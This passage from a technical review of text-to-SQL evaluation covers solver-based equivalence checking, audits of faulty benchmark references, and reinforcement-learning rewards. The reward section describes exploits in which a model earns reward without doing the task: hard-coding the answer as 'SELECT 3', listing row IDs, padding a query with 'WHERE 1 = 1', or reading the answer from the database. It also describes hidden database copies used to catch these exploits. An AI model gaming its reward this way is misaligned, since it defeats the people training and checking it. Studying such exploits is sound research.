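$$\big(x_1 > 2 \rightarrow x_4 = x_1 \wedge \neg \mathrm{Del}(r_2)\big) \ \wedge \ \big(x_1 \le 2 \rightarrow \mathrm{Del}(r_2)\big)$$

The last constraint is that the results differ, $r_1 \neq r_2$. All three constraints go to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

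If $x_1$ is 1 or less, both results are empty. If it is 3 or more, both queries return it. The only other whole number is 2, which only query 1 returns. So the solver finds $x_1 = 2$, and the separating database is a table with one row, whose `id` is 2. If no value had worked, the solver would have proved that the queries agree on every table with at most one row.

The distilled test suites take such values from the reference query alone, whereas the solver derives them from both queries. The solver can therefore also detect a condition found only in the generated query, such as the extra "above 10" that the suites missed on WikiSQL.

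Realistic queries need more unknowns and constraints, but the method stays the same. VeriEQL treated a date as a single number, so it could compare two dates but not extract the year. SpotIt uses three unknowns for year, month and day, with constraints on the length of each month, including February in leap years. This change, along with similar additions for text and type conversions, raised the share of query pairs the checker could translate from about 85% to about 95%.

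### From the solver's answer to a score

SpotIt compares each generated query that passed on BIRD's own database with its reference query. It starts with a bound of $K = 1$ and raises it by one, up to 5, each time the solver proves the queries equivalent within the current bound. Any database it finds on which the two queries differ is therefore as small as possible, which makes it easy to read.

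SpotIt then runs both queries on the solver's database in SQLite and discards the counterexample if the results are the same. Such spurious counterexamples arise because the translation into constraints isn't exact. In one case, both queries looked for the owner of the most-viewed post, but the solver had left every view count empty, so any post could come first. The solver's model of sorting picked different owners for the two queries, while SQLite returned the same owner for both. Depending on the system, between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this check.

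Finally, SpotIt can reuse a database that exposed one system's query to test the other systems' queries for the same question.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to ten systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. In their introduction, they report that accuracy dropped by 11.3% to 14.2%. Their detailed results show slightly different drops of 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, or 10.2 to 14.3 when the systems share counterexamples. The table shows the top six systems, with shared counterexamples. The labels 32B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

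| System | BIRD's database (%) | After SpotIt (%) | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32 | 57.82 | 1 | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 59.13 | 2 | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 55.02 | 3 | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 59.00 | 4 | 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17 | 57.95 | 5 | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 55.80 | 6 | 5 |

The other four systems kept their ranks. The top six had started less than four points apart, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

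SpotIt's solver found more differences than SynSQL's model-written databases did. SynSQL lowered the scores of CSC-SQL, Alpha-SQL, RSL-SQL and OmniSQL by 7.4 to 9.1 points, and SpotIt lowered them by 11.9 to 14.3 points, from nearly identical starting scores. SpotIt averages under four seconds for each counterexample it finds.

#### What the check leaves out

The bound of 5 seems to miss few differences on BIRD. When the researchers varied the bound from 1 to 7 for CSC-SQL, the number of separating databases rose markedly between bounds of 1 and 2 and hardly at all beyond 3. But this experiment only covers sizes the solver can handle. The solver still can't handle a condition on a count of 5,000 rows, and the test suites mostly couldn't either.

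A bigger gap is the SQL that SpotIt can't translate, including recursive queries and window functions, which compute things like a rank or a running total across rows. On the 135 SQLite questions in Spider 2.0, it could translate only 61% of OmniSQL's passing queries and 51% of GPT-5's. More than half of the queries it couldn't translate used window functions. When SpotIt can't translate a pair, or the solver runs out of time, the generated query still counts as passing, so the hardest queries are the least likely to get a real check.

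The solver also doesn't check whether the data it generates is plausible, and one of its patients was born on 1 January of the year 1000. That date does no harm, but other implausible values can make a usable query fail. The same group tried to reduce this problem with SpotIt+.

### Solvers used in other ways

ParSEval, a tool from Chen and colleagues, also uses a solver, but it tests the queries rather than proving anything about them. It breaks a query into its operations and asks the solver for rows that exercise each outcome: a row that finds a match in a join and one that doesn't, a row that passes a filter and one that fails it, and a row with a missing value. Then it runs both queries on the resulting databases. In one of its examples, the reference query counts the school names in a county and the generated query counts the school codes. With three schools, one of which has no name,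 the results are 2 and 3. If the tester declares that every school must have a name, the two queries agree. ParSEval reuses earlier databases where it can, which saves time on a large benchmark. If none of its databases reveals a difference between two queries, another small database still might.

Both tools use the reference query as the standard, whereas SQLDriller also checks the reference itself. In *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model write several different queries for a question. An equivalence checker finds small databases on which these queries return different results from one another and from the reference. A language model then answers the question from the rows in each database, without writing SQL. Each query scores a point for every database on which its result matches the model's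 answer, and the tool flags the reference if another query scores higher.

One Spider question asks for the name of each aircraft and the number of flights it has completed. The database has two aircraft, a Boeing with no flights and an Airbus with one. The model's query returns 0 for the Boeing and 1 for the Airbus. The reference query joins aircraft to flights, so it leaves out the Boeing, which has no flights to match.

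SQLDriller depends on a model that can misread the rows, and it can't flag a reference query unless at least one alternative is better. It also assumes the question makes sense as written.

### When the reference is the query at fault

Klopfenstein and colleagues were looking for errors in generated queries, and they found some. But when they read the counterexamples, the reference query was wrong more often than the generated one.

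One BIRD question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The laboratory table stores the result in a column called `rnp`, where `-` and `+-` both count as normal. The two queries differ in how they filter on it:

```sql
-- Reference query
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'

-- Generated query
WHERE NOT laboratory.rnp IN ('-', '+-')
```

Whoever wrote the reference query presumably meant "neither `-` nor `+-`". SQL instead treats the filter as two separate conditions, so a row passes if `rnp` is not `-` or if the text `'+-'` is true. SQLite converts text to a number when it needs a true-or-false value, and because `+-` isn't a number, it becomes 0, which means false. The filter is therefore equivalent to `rnp != '-'`, which excludes patients whose result is `-` but wrongly accepts those whose result is `+-`.

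On BIRD's database, both queries return 28 August 1989, so execution accuracy counts the generated query as correct. SpotIt's database contains one patient with one laboratory result, `+-`. The reference returns that patient's date of birth, and the generated query correctly returns nothing. All ten systems wrote a query that differed from the reference on this question, so a score based on SpotIt would count all ten as wrong.

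The researchers examined 50 of CSC-SQL's counterexamples. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in more than half. They also examined the 36 questions on which all ten systems had passed on BIRD's database but failed SpotIt. The reference query was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two.

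A faulty reference query can also give the right answer by luck. Alrashed and colleagues describe a BIRD question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. The reference uses `COUNT(city)`, which counts rows, and is correct only because each city in that county has one row. The same method would overcount in Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 cities. A generated query with `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` is better, but while it passes on the original database, it is marked wrong on any generated database that repeats a city.

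### How many references are wrong

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, audited the 498 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public. They counted a question as faulty if it had at least one of four kinds of error.

- The query doesn't follow the question. For example, the question asks for values strictly between two limits, but SQL's `BETWEEN` includes the limits.
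- The query misreads the data. Several questions about schools use a table that also lists school districts, and the reference fails to filter them out.
- The query or the hint gets the subject wrong. In Formula 1 data, the status "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the leader, but some references treat such drivers as not having finished.
- The question is ambiguous. One asks for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column.

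Errors were found in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 66.1% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions. Misreading the data was the most common kind of error in both.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), a longer version of the paper, describes the procedure in more detail. An AI agent ran test queries against the database for each question and wrote a report. Two researchers then independently judged every question the agent had flagged, and all four researchers discussed the disagreements. They confirmed 83% of the agent's findings on BIRD. They then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database and added errors from an earlier audit. The longer version used a later release of Spider 2.0-Snow and found errors in 76 questions (62.8%), compared with 80 in the shorter version. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated the reference queries again in October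 2025, so neither figure describes the current benchmark.

The 52.8% in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* covers faults anywhere in a question's materials, not just in the reference query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data* (2026) reports that the corrected version of the same BIRD questions changes 26.5% of the reference queries, 17.7% of the questions and 19.4% of the hints, with some overlap.

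Other audits of BIRD's development set produced different totals. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports correcting 412 questions by hand after checking whether the question, hint and query were consistent with each other.

| Audit | Questions checked | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| MCI-SQL | full development set | 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues | random sample of 200 | 34% |
| Yang and colleagues | full development set | 50.1% |
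| Jin and colleagues | 498 in BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

Part of the spread comes from how strict the auditors were. An auditor who reads "each aircraft" as including those that have never flown will mark the reference query wrong, while one who thinks the question is about aircraft in service may accept it. The exact error rate is therefore hard to determine, but even the lowest figure in the table is large compared with the few points separating the leading systems.

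Repairing the references is slow. BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025 after a review by five PhD students and industry engineers. Zhou and colleagues checked it against the 68 errors in their own sample and found 47 of them unchanged. Their tool, SALUS, searches for errors automatically, using much the same clue as the 36 questions in the SpotIt study. Several models from different companies each write a query, and the reference becomes suspect when they agree with one another but not with it. SALUS combines this with other signals, such as whether a question that says "how many" leads to a `COUNT`, and learns which model to trust on which type of query. On 298 BIRD questions with hand-checked labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for SQLDriller. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are really wrong with the share of wrong items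 that the tool flags. A perfect score is 1.)

### What happens to the scores after correction

Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and found that 48 needed correcting. They then ran five leading systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from fourth place to first. OpenSearch-SQL, which had been first, fell from 71% to 69% and came third.

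Much of the contrast between CHESS and OpenSearch-SQL comes from whether they used `DISTINCT` inside `COUNT`. In several questions the annotators left it out, so their queries counted rows when they should have counted different items. CHESS lost points because it correctly included `DISTINCT`, while OpenSearch-SQL gained points by repeating the annotators' mistake in four of these questions.

The longer study tested 16 systems. Twelve improved and four got worse, with relative changes between −7% and +31%. Systems moved five places in the ranking on average, and the largest moves were nine places in either direction. The researchers compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but at only 0.32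 with the ranking on the corrected questions.

With 100 questions, each answer is worth one point, so some of these changes are probably noise. Zhou and colleagues simulated the effect of a 37% error rate on the full set and concluded that a gap of less than about five points between two systems does not reliably show which is better. By that standard, the top system on the development set could not be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

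Correcting the reference queries doesn't always raise scores. When Yang and colleagues corrected those in Spider's test set and BIRD's development set, all six models they tested scored lower, by 5.6 to 23.9 points. DAIL-SQL, for instance, fell from 83.7% to 61.8% on Spider. The likely reason is that these models had learned the annotators' mistakes from the benchmarks' own examples, either through training or from samples in the prompt. Spider's training data contains more than 150 queries with the same faulty join as the aircraft query. Three leading models reproduced that join on all ten similar questions the researchers tried, and stopped doing so after retraining on corrected examples. The audit of 16 systems partly fits this pattern, since the largest fall was for SFT CodeS-15B, a model trained on benchmark examples. That audit also clarified vague questions, which made the task easier.

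### Reading a drop in accuracy

Renggli and colleagues separate prediction errors from evaluation errors, which a single score mixes together. In a prediction error, the system writes no query that runs, or writes one that fits no valid reading of the question. In an evaluation error, the scorer accepts a wrong query (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative).

An error can originate somewhere other than where it appears. In one of their examples, a column records a person's status as `T`, `F` or `S`, but the schema describes it only as a single character. A system that guesses `N` for inactive people has made a prediction error, though even a human expert couldn't have known the right value without seeing the data. Evaluation errors can come from a faulty reference or from the rule for comparing results, and changing the rule often trades wrongly accepted queries for wrongly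 rejected ones, or the reverse. For example, a scorer that ignores duplicate rows will accept a query that should have removed them, but one that counts duplicates will reject queries over harmless repetition.

If $a$ is the share of all questions on which the scorer accepts a wrong query, and $b$ is the share on which it rejects a right one, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + a - b$$

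Adding separating databases lowers $a$, as intended. But if faulty references aren't corrected, it also raises $b$, because a correct query that used to match a faulty reference by chance now fails. Both changes lower the score, so we can't distinguish them using the score alone.

CSC-SQL's score drops by 13.5 points under SpotIt, or 207 queries. If 26% of those queries were really wrong, as in the sample of 50, the system's own mistakes account for about 3.5 points, though the small sample leaves a range of roughly 2 to 5. Most of the remaining 10 points come from faulty references and ambiguous questions. The drops measured with SynSQL and the distilled test suites should be read with the same caution, since both methods compare generated queries with the benchmark's references.

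A stricter test can move a score further from the truth. Across the 16 systems, correcting the 100 BIRD questions changed an average of 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Some of that gain came from the clearer questions, but the result suggests that $b$ was already larger than $a$ and that the original scores were, on average, too low. Testing on more databases with the same references would have lowered them further.

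It therefore makes sense to repair the references before adding databases. For example, one question asked which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, but the reference sorted lap times as text, which treats 11 minutes as less than 2 minutes. The auditors rewrote the query to convert the times to numbers, then inserted a driver with an 11-minute lap so that any system making the same mistake would fail. Only six of the 100 questions needed new rows. Leaving those rows out hardly changed the corrected ranking of systems (correlation 0.95), so on this sample, faulty questions, hints and references distorted the ranking far more than missing rows did.

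## Training models on rewards computed from one database

Developers also use the comparison with a reference result to train models, rewarding queries whose results match. A wrong query can return the reference result by coincidence. In an evaluation, this makes the system look better than it is. In training, it rewards the model for the wrong query and makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

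### How a model learns from query results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a reward function scores each attempt. For text-to-SQL, the model writes several queries for one question, and a program runs each one and compares its result with the reference result. In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a match, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns something else, and 0 for a query that fails to run. They also tried more detailed rewards, but their models became "lazy" and settled for partial credit.

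Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each query with the others in its group, meaning those the model wrote for the same question. If query $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes queries with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every query in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

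Suppose a model writes six queries for the shop's question "How many customers have paid for at least one order?", to which the answer is 3. Two are correct. One counts everyone in the customers table, which also gives 3, and one is `SELECT 3`. The other two count paid orders and return 5. If a query earns 1 for returning 3 and 0 otherwise, the four queries that return 3 each have an advantage of about 0.7, and the other two each have about −1.4. Training therefore encourages the two faulty queries that return 3 as strongly as the correct ones.

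Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, measure how well a reward $R$ detects a type of error $e$ by the difference in average reward between queries with and without it:

$$\mathrm{RES}(R, e) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\right|$$

They prove that if this difference is zero, training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. In their simulation, a faulty join that never changed the result stayed in 20% of queries after 2,000 training steps. When it changed the result 30% of the time, its frequency fell to 5.4% within 500 steps. The simulation adjusted two error probabilities rather than training a language model, but it suggests that a model can unlearn a mistake that often goes unnoticed, as long as some questions expose it.

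### Accidents and exploits

A model that counts every customer has misunderstood the task, but its query happens to return the right result on this database. `SELECT 3` is an exploit because it earns the reward without doing the task. An agent that can explore the database during training can find the answer there and write it into its final query. It can also list the IDs of the rows it found, as in `WHERE customer_id IN (1, 2, 3)`. If the reference result is empty, any query with an impossible condition earns full reward. Yao and colleagues removed about 1,400 BIRD questions and 1,700 Spider questions from their training data because the reference queries returned empty results or took too long to run.

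Rai and colleagues found an exploit in the reward function of AgentTune, a public tool for training agents. A query padded with the meaningless condition `WHERE 1 = 1`, followed by the answer "yes", received the same reward as a genuine query on all 314 yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "yes". The maintainers have since fixed the reward function.

During training, queries can often earn rewards by matching the reference answer by accident. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data* reports a 300-step trial with Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model. The researchers used the bounded equivalence checker VeriEQL to test queries that had earned the reward. On average, 32.8% of the rewards went to queries not equivalent to the reference, and this share did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the question asked for a customer's average spending per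 order, but the model's query averaged item prices. The answers matched because each of that customer's orders contained one item. Some of the other differences may only appear on data that no real business would have, so 32.8% may overstate the practical problem.

### Rewards from hidden copies

Rai and colleagues tried to close both gaps by also running the model's final query on copies of the database that the model never sees. Let $D_0$ be the original database and $D_1, \dots, D_K$ the copies. For each database, $C_k$ is 1 if the model's query and the reference query return the same result on $D_k$, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary single-database reward is

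$$\tilde{R} = C_0$$

The strict counterfactual reward requires a match on every database:

$$R = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k$$

The mean counterfactual reward requires a match on the original and then pays for the share of copies that match:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{C_0\,(C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_K)}{K}$$

With two copies, a query that matches on the original and on only one copy earns 1 under the single-database reward, 0 under the strict form and 0.5 under the mean form.

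One of their questions was how many different customers bought a grocery product in 2025. The model wrote a query that counted orders instead. In the original database, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned full reward. In a copy with different customers, two of the buyers had placed five orders between them, so the query returned 15 when the correct answer was 12.

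A program makes each training copy of the database by applying one edit to the rows the question is about. The edit either changes the correct result (answer-changing) or keeps it the same but adds rows that would make a particular kind of wrong query return the wrong result (answer-preserving).

| Edit | Correct answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Add new customers with orders | changes | answers or row numbers written into the query |
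| Give an existing customer another order | stays the same | counting orders instead of customers |
| Split a payment into two instalments | stays the same | a join that counts the same order twice |
| Add cancelled orders | stays the same | a missing filter on order status |
| Add customers without orders | stays the same | counting everyone in the customers table |
| Add an outdated record | stays the same | using an old record instead of the current one |

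Using only one kind of edit would let some wrong queries pass. If the correct answer is still 10 after an edit, `SELECT 10` still passes. If the edit adds two customers with one order each, the numbers of customers and orders both rise to 12, so the query that counts orders still passes.

### What the reward accepts

Before training any models, Rai and colleagues audited the rewards on 1,302 questions about synthetic retail databases. They used 1,814 queries with realistic bugs, 2,839 constructed exploits and 2,847 correct queries. The second row of the table uses one random copy of each kind, and the third uses copies from a separate generator that was not designed around the bugs.

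| Databases used for the reward | Buggy queries paid in full | Exploits paid in full | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0 |
| Original and two random copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0 of 2,847 |
| Original and copies from the separate generator | 17.2% | 2.3% | 0 of 3,017 |

The similar results in the last two rows show that the method doesn't depend on knowing the bugs in advance. But the 43% reduction for buggy queries fell short of the researchers' 50% target. Queries that didn't subtract refunds, for example, still earned full reward 37.7% of the time, down from 54.5%.

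The exploit figures depend on the mix of exploits that the researchers built. Of the 2,839 exploits, 1,302 returned the answer as a constant, 1,302 returned nothing, and 235 used fixed row numbers. The single-database reward accepted all the constants and fixed row numbers, which make up the 54.1%. Every constant failed on the copies, but 54 of the 235 queries with fixed row numbers (23%) still passed because the edit had left those rows as the right answer.

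No correct query failed, but the questions were clean and synthetic. The researchers checked every reference answer against a second program written in Python and excluded the wrong ones. On BIRD, where many references are wrong, testing on extra databases would also penalise correct queries.

A larger database can't replace the copies. When the researchers used one database with 150 customers, as many as the original and two copies combined, only 7.8% of buggy queries passed. That is a smaller share than passed with the copies, but every constant and every fixed row number still earned full reward. The model can look up the answer in a database of any size if that same database determines the reward.

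Many training programs ignore repeated rows when they compare query results, as BIRD's scorer does. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a system whose reward still compares unordered sets of rows on one database. In the audit, this looser comparison raised the share of buggy queries that received full reward from 29.5% to 37.5%. It accepted all 203 queries that had left out a necessary `DISTINCT`.

Coincidental matches also occur outside these synthetic databases. The distilled test suites rejected up to 14.9% of passing answers from the eight published Spider systems mentioned earlier, and a Claude-based system had the highest share. For the small models that Rai and colleagues trained, the share was 18% to 28%.

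### Training with the stricter reward

Rai and colleagues then tested whether the stricter reward produces a better model. They first trained Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 353 scripted examples. From that starting point, they ran 60 steps of GRPO with the single-database reward and, separately, 60 steps with the mean counterfactual reward, keeping everything else the same. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, which changed the order of the questions and other random elements of training.

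The test had 331 questions of types the model had not seen in training. An answer counted as correct only if the query matched the reference on the original database and on four new copies. The starting model scored 9.4%. The table also gives the difference on Spider, measured with the distilled test suites.

| Seed | Single-database reward (%) | Counterfactual reward (%) | Difference (points) | Difference on Spider (points) |
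|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 9.0 | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.8 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 7.6 | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7 | 8.4 | −3.2 | +1.6 |

On the retail questions, the model trained with the counterfactual reward ended slightly below its starting point. On Spider, it scored 29.3%, compared with 27.8% for the model trained with the single-database reward and 29.1% for the starting model. Most of the gap between the two trained models on Spider therefore comes from the single-database reward making the model worse.

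Neither difference is reliable. One of the three seeds reversed the direction of both, so an experiment with only one seed could have made either reward look better. The 95% intervals across seeds both include zero, running from −13.7 to +7.3 points on the retail questions and from −3.2 to +6.4 on Spider.

The authors attribute this to how rarely the two rewards disagreed. Between 84% and 88% of the queries written during training matched on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those matches failed on a copy, so the rewards differed on about 5% to 7% of queries. GRPO weakened the training signal further, because a group of queries with equal rewards contributes nothing to it. In one run with the counterfactual reward, only 28 of 240 groups had unequal rewards, and the single-database reward would have produced 26 such groups.

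A second experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers chose 36 hard questions on which 89% of the starting model's matches were coincidental, and trained on them with the strict reward. The share of queries that passed on the original database but failed on a copy stayed at about 53% during this training, whereas it rose from 58.8% to 72.9% under the single-database reward. The rewards now disagreed often, yet the model trained with the strict one still scored no better on the retail test (6.3% against 7.1%), though it gained 2.1 points on Spider. This is weak evidence, from one seed and 36 questions, but it suggests that withholding reward from wrong queries isn't enough if the model seldom finds the right ones.

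The test was also difficult for such a small model. Of its 331 questions, 214 required the model to ignore outdated records, which no training question had required. The study used only one synthetic schema, and a larger model, longer training or real business data could give a different result.

### When a faulty reward does harm

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning. In the programming experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), reversing the test results for a random 20% of groups lowered accuracy by about one point or less, though given the uncertainty, the true loss could be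 larger.

A repeatable error in the reward can ruin a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a reward wrongly accepted answers that used the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the model stopped exploiting the same error when it occurred only half the time. The buggy queries in Rai and colleagues' audit passed 29.5% of the time, so a model that keeps making such mistakes will usually lose reward for them. This may be why coincidental matches fell from 10.7% to 5.9% of all matches in one of the main runs, even under the single-database reward.

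Writing the answer into the query is the more dangerous error because it passes every time, but the small model never discovered it. Rai and colleagues read 48 of the model's wrong attempts and found only ordinary mistakes, such as using the order date instead of the payment date. They also planted a table of saved answers in each database and taught the model to read it. Training with either reward removed this habit, because the table covered only half the questions and a query that computed the answer from the data earned more reward on average. The counterfactual reward is best at stopping exploits, and these runs had hardly any.

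The closest parallel study in programming also found no gain from more tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi compare rewards based on about three tests per task with rewards based on about 105, using five seeds for each. They report that the weaker tests inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new tasks.

Two text-to-SQL studies found gains from stricter rewards. *DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) kept a single database but made the reward check duplicates and, where the question required it, row order. For a model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary execution accuracy on BIRD barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.6%, but accuracy under the stricter comparison rose from 63.7% to 66.7%. The model trained with the looser reward, which ignored duplicates and row order, had trouble with `DISTINCT` and sorting.

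The Kimi-K2.6 study lowered the reward from 1 to 0.8 when a query returned the same result as the reference but VeriEQL found a difference between the two. It also penalised the model for skipping a required check of the evidence supplied with BIRD's questions. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of a BIRD test set, but the study doesn't separate their effects. The quality of the references mattered more. Training on 2,500 corrected examples raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points without the new reward, whereas training on BIRD's original examples lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points despite the new reward.

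## Saved queries after the data or the business definitions change

A query that passed its tests may stay in a dashboard or monthly report for years without anyone reading it again. Even if nobody edits it, its results can become wrong because new rows expose an error that was there from the start, or because the organisation changes what a term such as "revenue" or "active customer" means.

Suppose the shop starts giving refunds and records them in a new table. The only refund so far is 10, which Ana received in February for her January order. The owner defines a month's revenue as its paid orders minus the refunds given that month, and saves this query:

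```sql
SELECT COALESCE(
  (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
   WHERE status = 'paid' AND strftime('%Y-%m', order_date) = :month)
  - (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM refunds
     WHERE strftime('%Y-%m', refund_date) = :month),
  0);
```

For February, the query correctly returns 55 − 10 = 45. In March the shop gives no refunds, so `SUM` has no rows to add and returns NULL, and 120 minus NULL is also NULL. `COALESCE` replaces that NULL with the value after the comma, so the report shows March revenue as 0 instead of 120.

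Suppose someone fixes that bug, and the query returns 40 for January. The owner then decides that a refund should reduce revenue in the month of the original sale. January's revenue becomes 30 and February's becomes 55, but the saved query still returns 40 and 45. The query's figures remain correct for anyone who wants monthly revenue as the shop first reported it, so a tester has to know which definition the user wants.

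An outdated saved query can also affect new queries. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* describes how its Cortex Analyst tool works out what "active" means from a saved query that counts active users and suggests a filter with that meaning for other questions. In *MEM-SQL*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) split verified queries into reusable parts and let six models use them. Average accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 37.1% without the saved queries, and the models needed 76.6% fewer input tokens. The researchers kept the stored queries fixed during the test, so the gain depends on the old definitions still applying.

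### Recording a definition

Companies often record their business definitions in a semantic layer. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) distinguish between a document that the model reads and code from which a program builds the SQL. They tested the document approach on 100 retail questions. Three leading models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly with only the schema and 67.7% to 68.7% with a short document of definitions added. Both authors work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, but even in their test, models given the document got almost a third of the answers wrong.

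In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define each version of a metric as a set of fields precise enough for a program to calculate the right answer. The fields also determine what the test data should contain.

| Field | What it settles | Data that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | whether to count sales or payments received | a January sale paid for in February |
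| Refunds | whether a refund counts in its own month or the month of the sale | a February refund for a January sale |
| Tax | whether amounts include tax | a sale with tax |
| Exchange rate | whether to use the rate from the sale date or from the date of the payment or refund | different rates on the two dates |
| Eligible sales | which order statuses count | a sale with an excluded status |
| Rounding | whether to round each amount or only the total | amounts for which the two methods differ |
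| Period and cutoff | which dates to cover, and how late a record may arrive | a refund recorded after the cutoff |

The cutoff matters because a report on January may use information from later months. Ana's refund can reduce January's revenue if the cutoff is the end of February, but not if it is the end of January.

A query conforms to version $v$ of a definition if it returns the defined value on every legal database:

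$$f(Q, D) = M_v(D) \quad \text{for every } D \in \mathcal{D}_v$$

$M_v(D)$ is the value that the definition gives on database $D$ for the requested period, and $\mathcal{D}_v$ contains every database that obeys both the schema and the business rules. For example, a refund can't exceed what the customer has paid, and a cancelled sale can't have a payment. The query is nonconforming if its result differs from $M_v(D)$ on even one database in $\mathcal{D}_v$. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the query conforms, because the tests may not include such a database.

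This resembles semantic equivalence but uses the definition instead of a reference query. It avoids errors in reference queries, but someone in the business still has to get the definition right.

### Choosing test data from the definition

The program first builds a pool of small databases from the old and new definitions and adds some randomly generated ones. It then chooses eight databases, including the current data, without using the query under test.

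To choose the test databases, the program changes one field of the definition at a time and recalculates the metric. A database tests a field only if the metric's value changes. For instance, having different exchange rates on two dates doesn't help if no sale or refund uses either date. The program repeatedly picks the database that scores highest on fields not yet tested, with four points for each field that differs between the old and new definitions and one point for each other field. The distilled test suites do something similar by making small changes to the reference query.

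The choice of test database matters because a particular change doesn't affect query results on many databases. Zhu and colleagues wrote correct queries for both versions of several definitions and ran them on 38 test databases. The queries for the two refund rules gave different results on 11 databases, and those for the two exchange-rate rules on only three. Versions that differed only in their documentation always gave the same results, so a new version number alone is not a reason to discard a query.

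Test generators that work only from the schema can handle these rules poorly. The researchers tried ParSEval, the solver-based generator from Chen and colleagues, on eight queries with a two-second limit per query. It produced sale dates in unusable formats and did not generate a usable test database for any of the queries.

### How many queries failed

The main experiment used 24 pairs of old and new definitions. In 20 pairs, the meaning of the metric changed. In the other four, only the documentation or an unrelated metric changed. Two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, each wrote one query for each version, with the full definition in the prompt. The researchers then checked each old query against both definitions and each new query against the new definition, for a total of 144 cases.

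They labeled the cases by running each query on 374 databases, 300 of which they kept out of the test pool. They found 104 nonconforming cases and 33 that agreed everywhere. The other seven were unresolved because the query failed on at least one database but never returned a wrong value. The last three columns of the table show how many of the nonconforming cases each test caught.

| Query and definition | Cases | Nonconforming | Current data | Generic test data | Definition-guided test data |
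|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old query, old definition | 48 | 34 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Old query, new definition | 48 | 42 | 27 | 42 | 42 |
| New query, new definition | 48 | 28 | 14 | 23 | 26 |
| All | 144 | 104 | 61 | 95 | 101 |

Checking queries against the current data missed 43 nonconforming cases because the query happened to return the right value. This check was least useful where the old and new definitions gave the same value on that data. Of 20 old queries in such cases, 19 did not conform to the new definition, and the check caught only eight of them.

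After a change of definition, 42 of the 48 saved queries failed, but 34 of those had already failed under their original definition. Only the other eight had been correct before the change. Writing new queries helped, but 28 of those 48 still failed. The most common mistake was the one in the shop's revenue query, where a period without refunds turns the total into 0.

Generic test data did nearly as well as definition-guided data, and both caught every error in old queries after a change. Both tests used eight databases from the same pool, but the generic test picked them without considering the definition. The comparison measures only the benefit of choosing among databases that were already mostly suitable, so random data could do worse.

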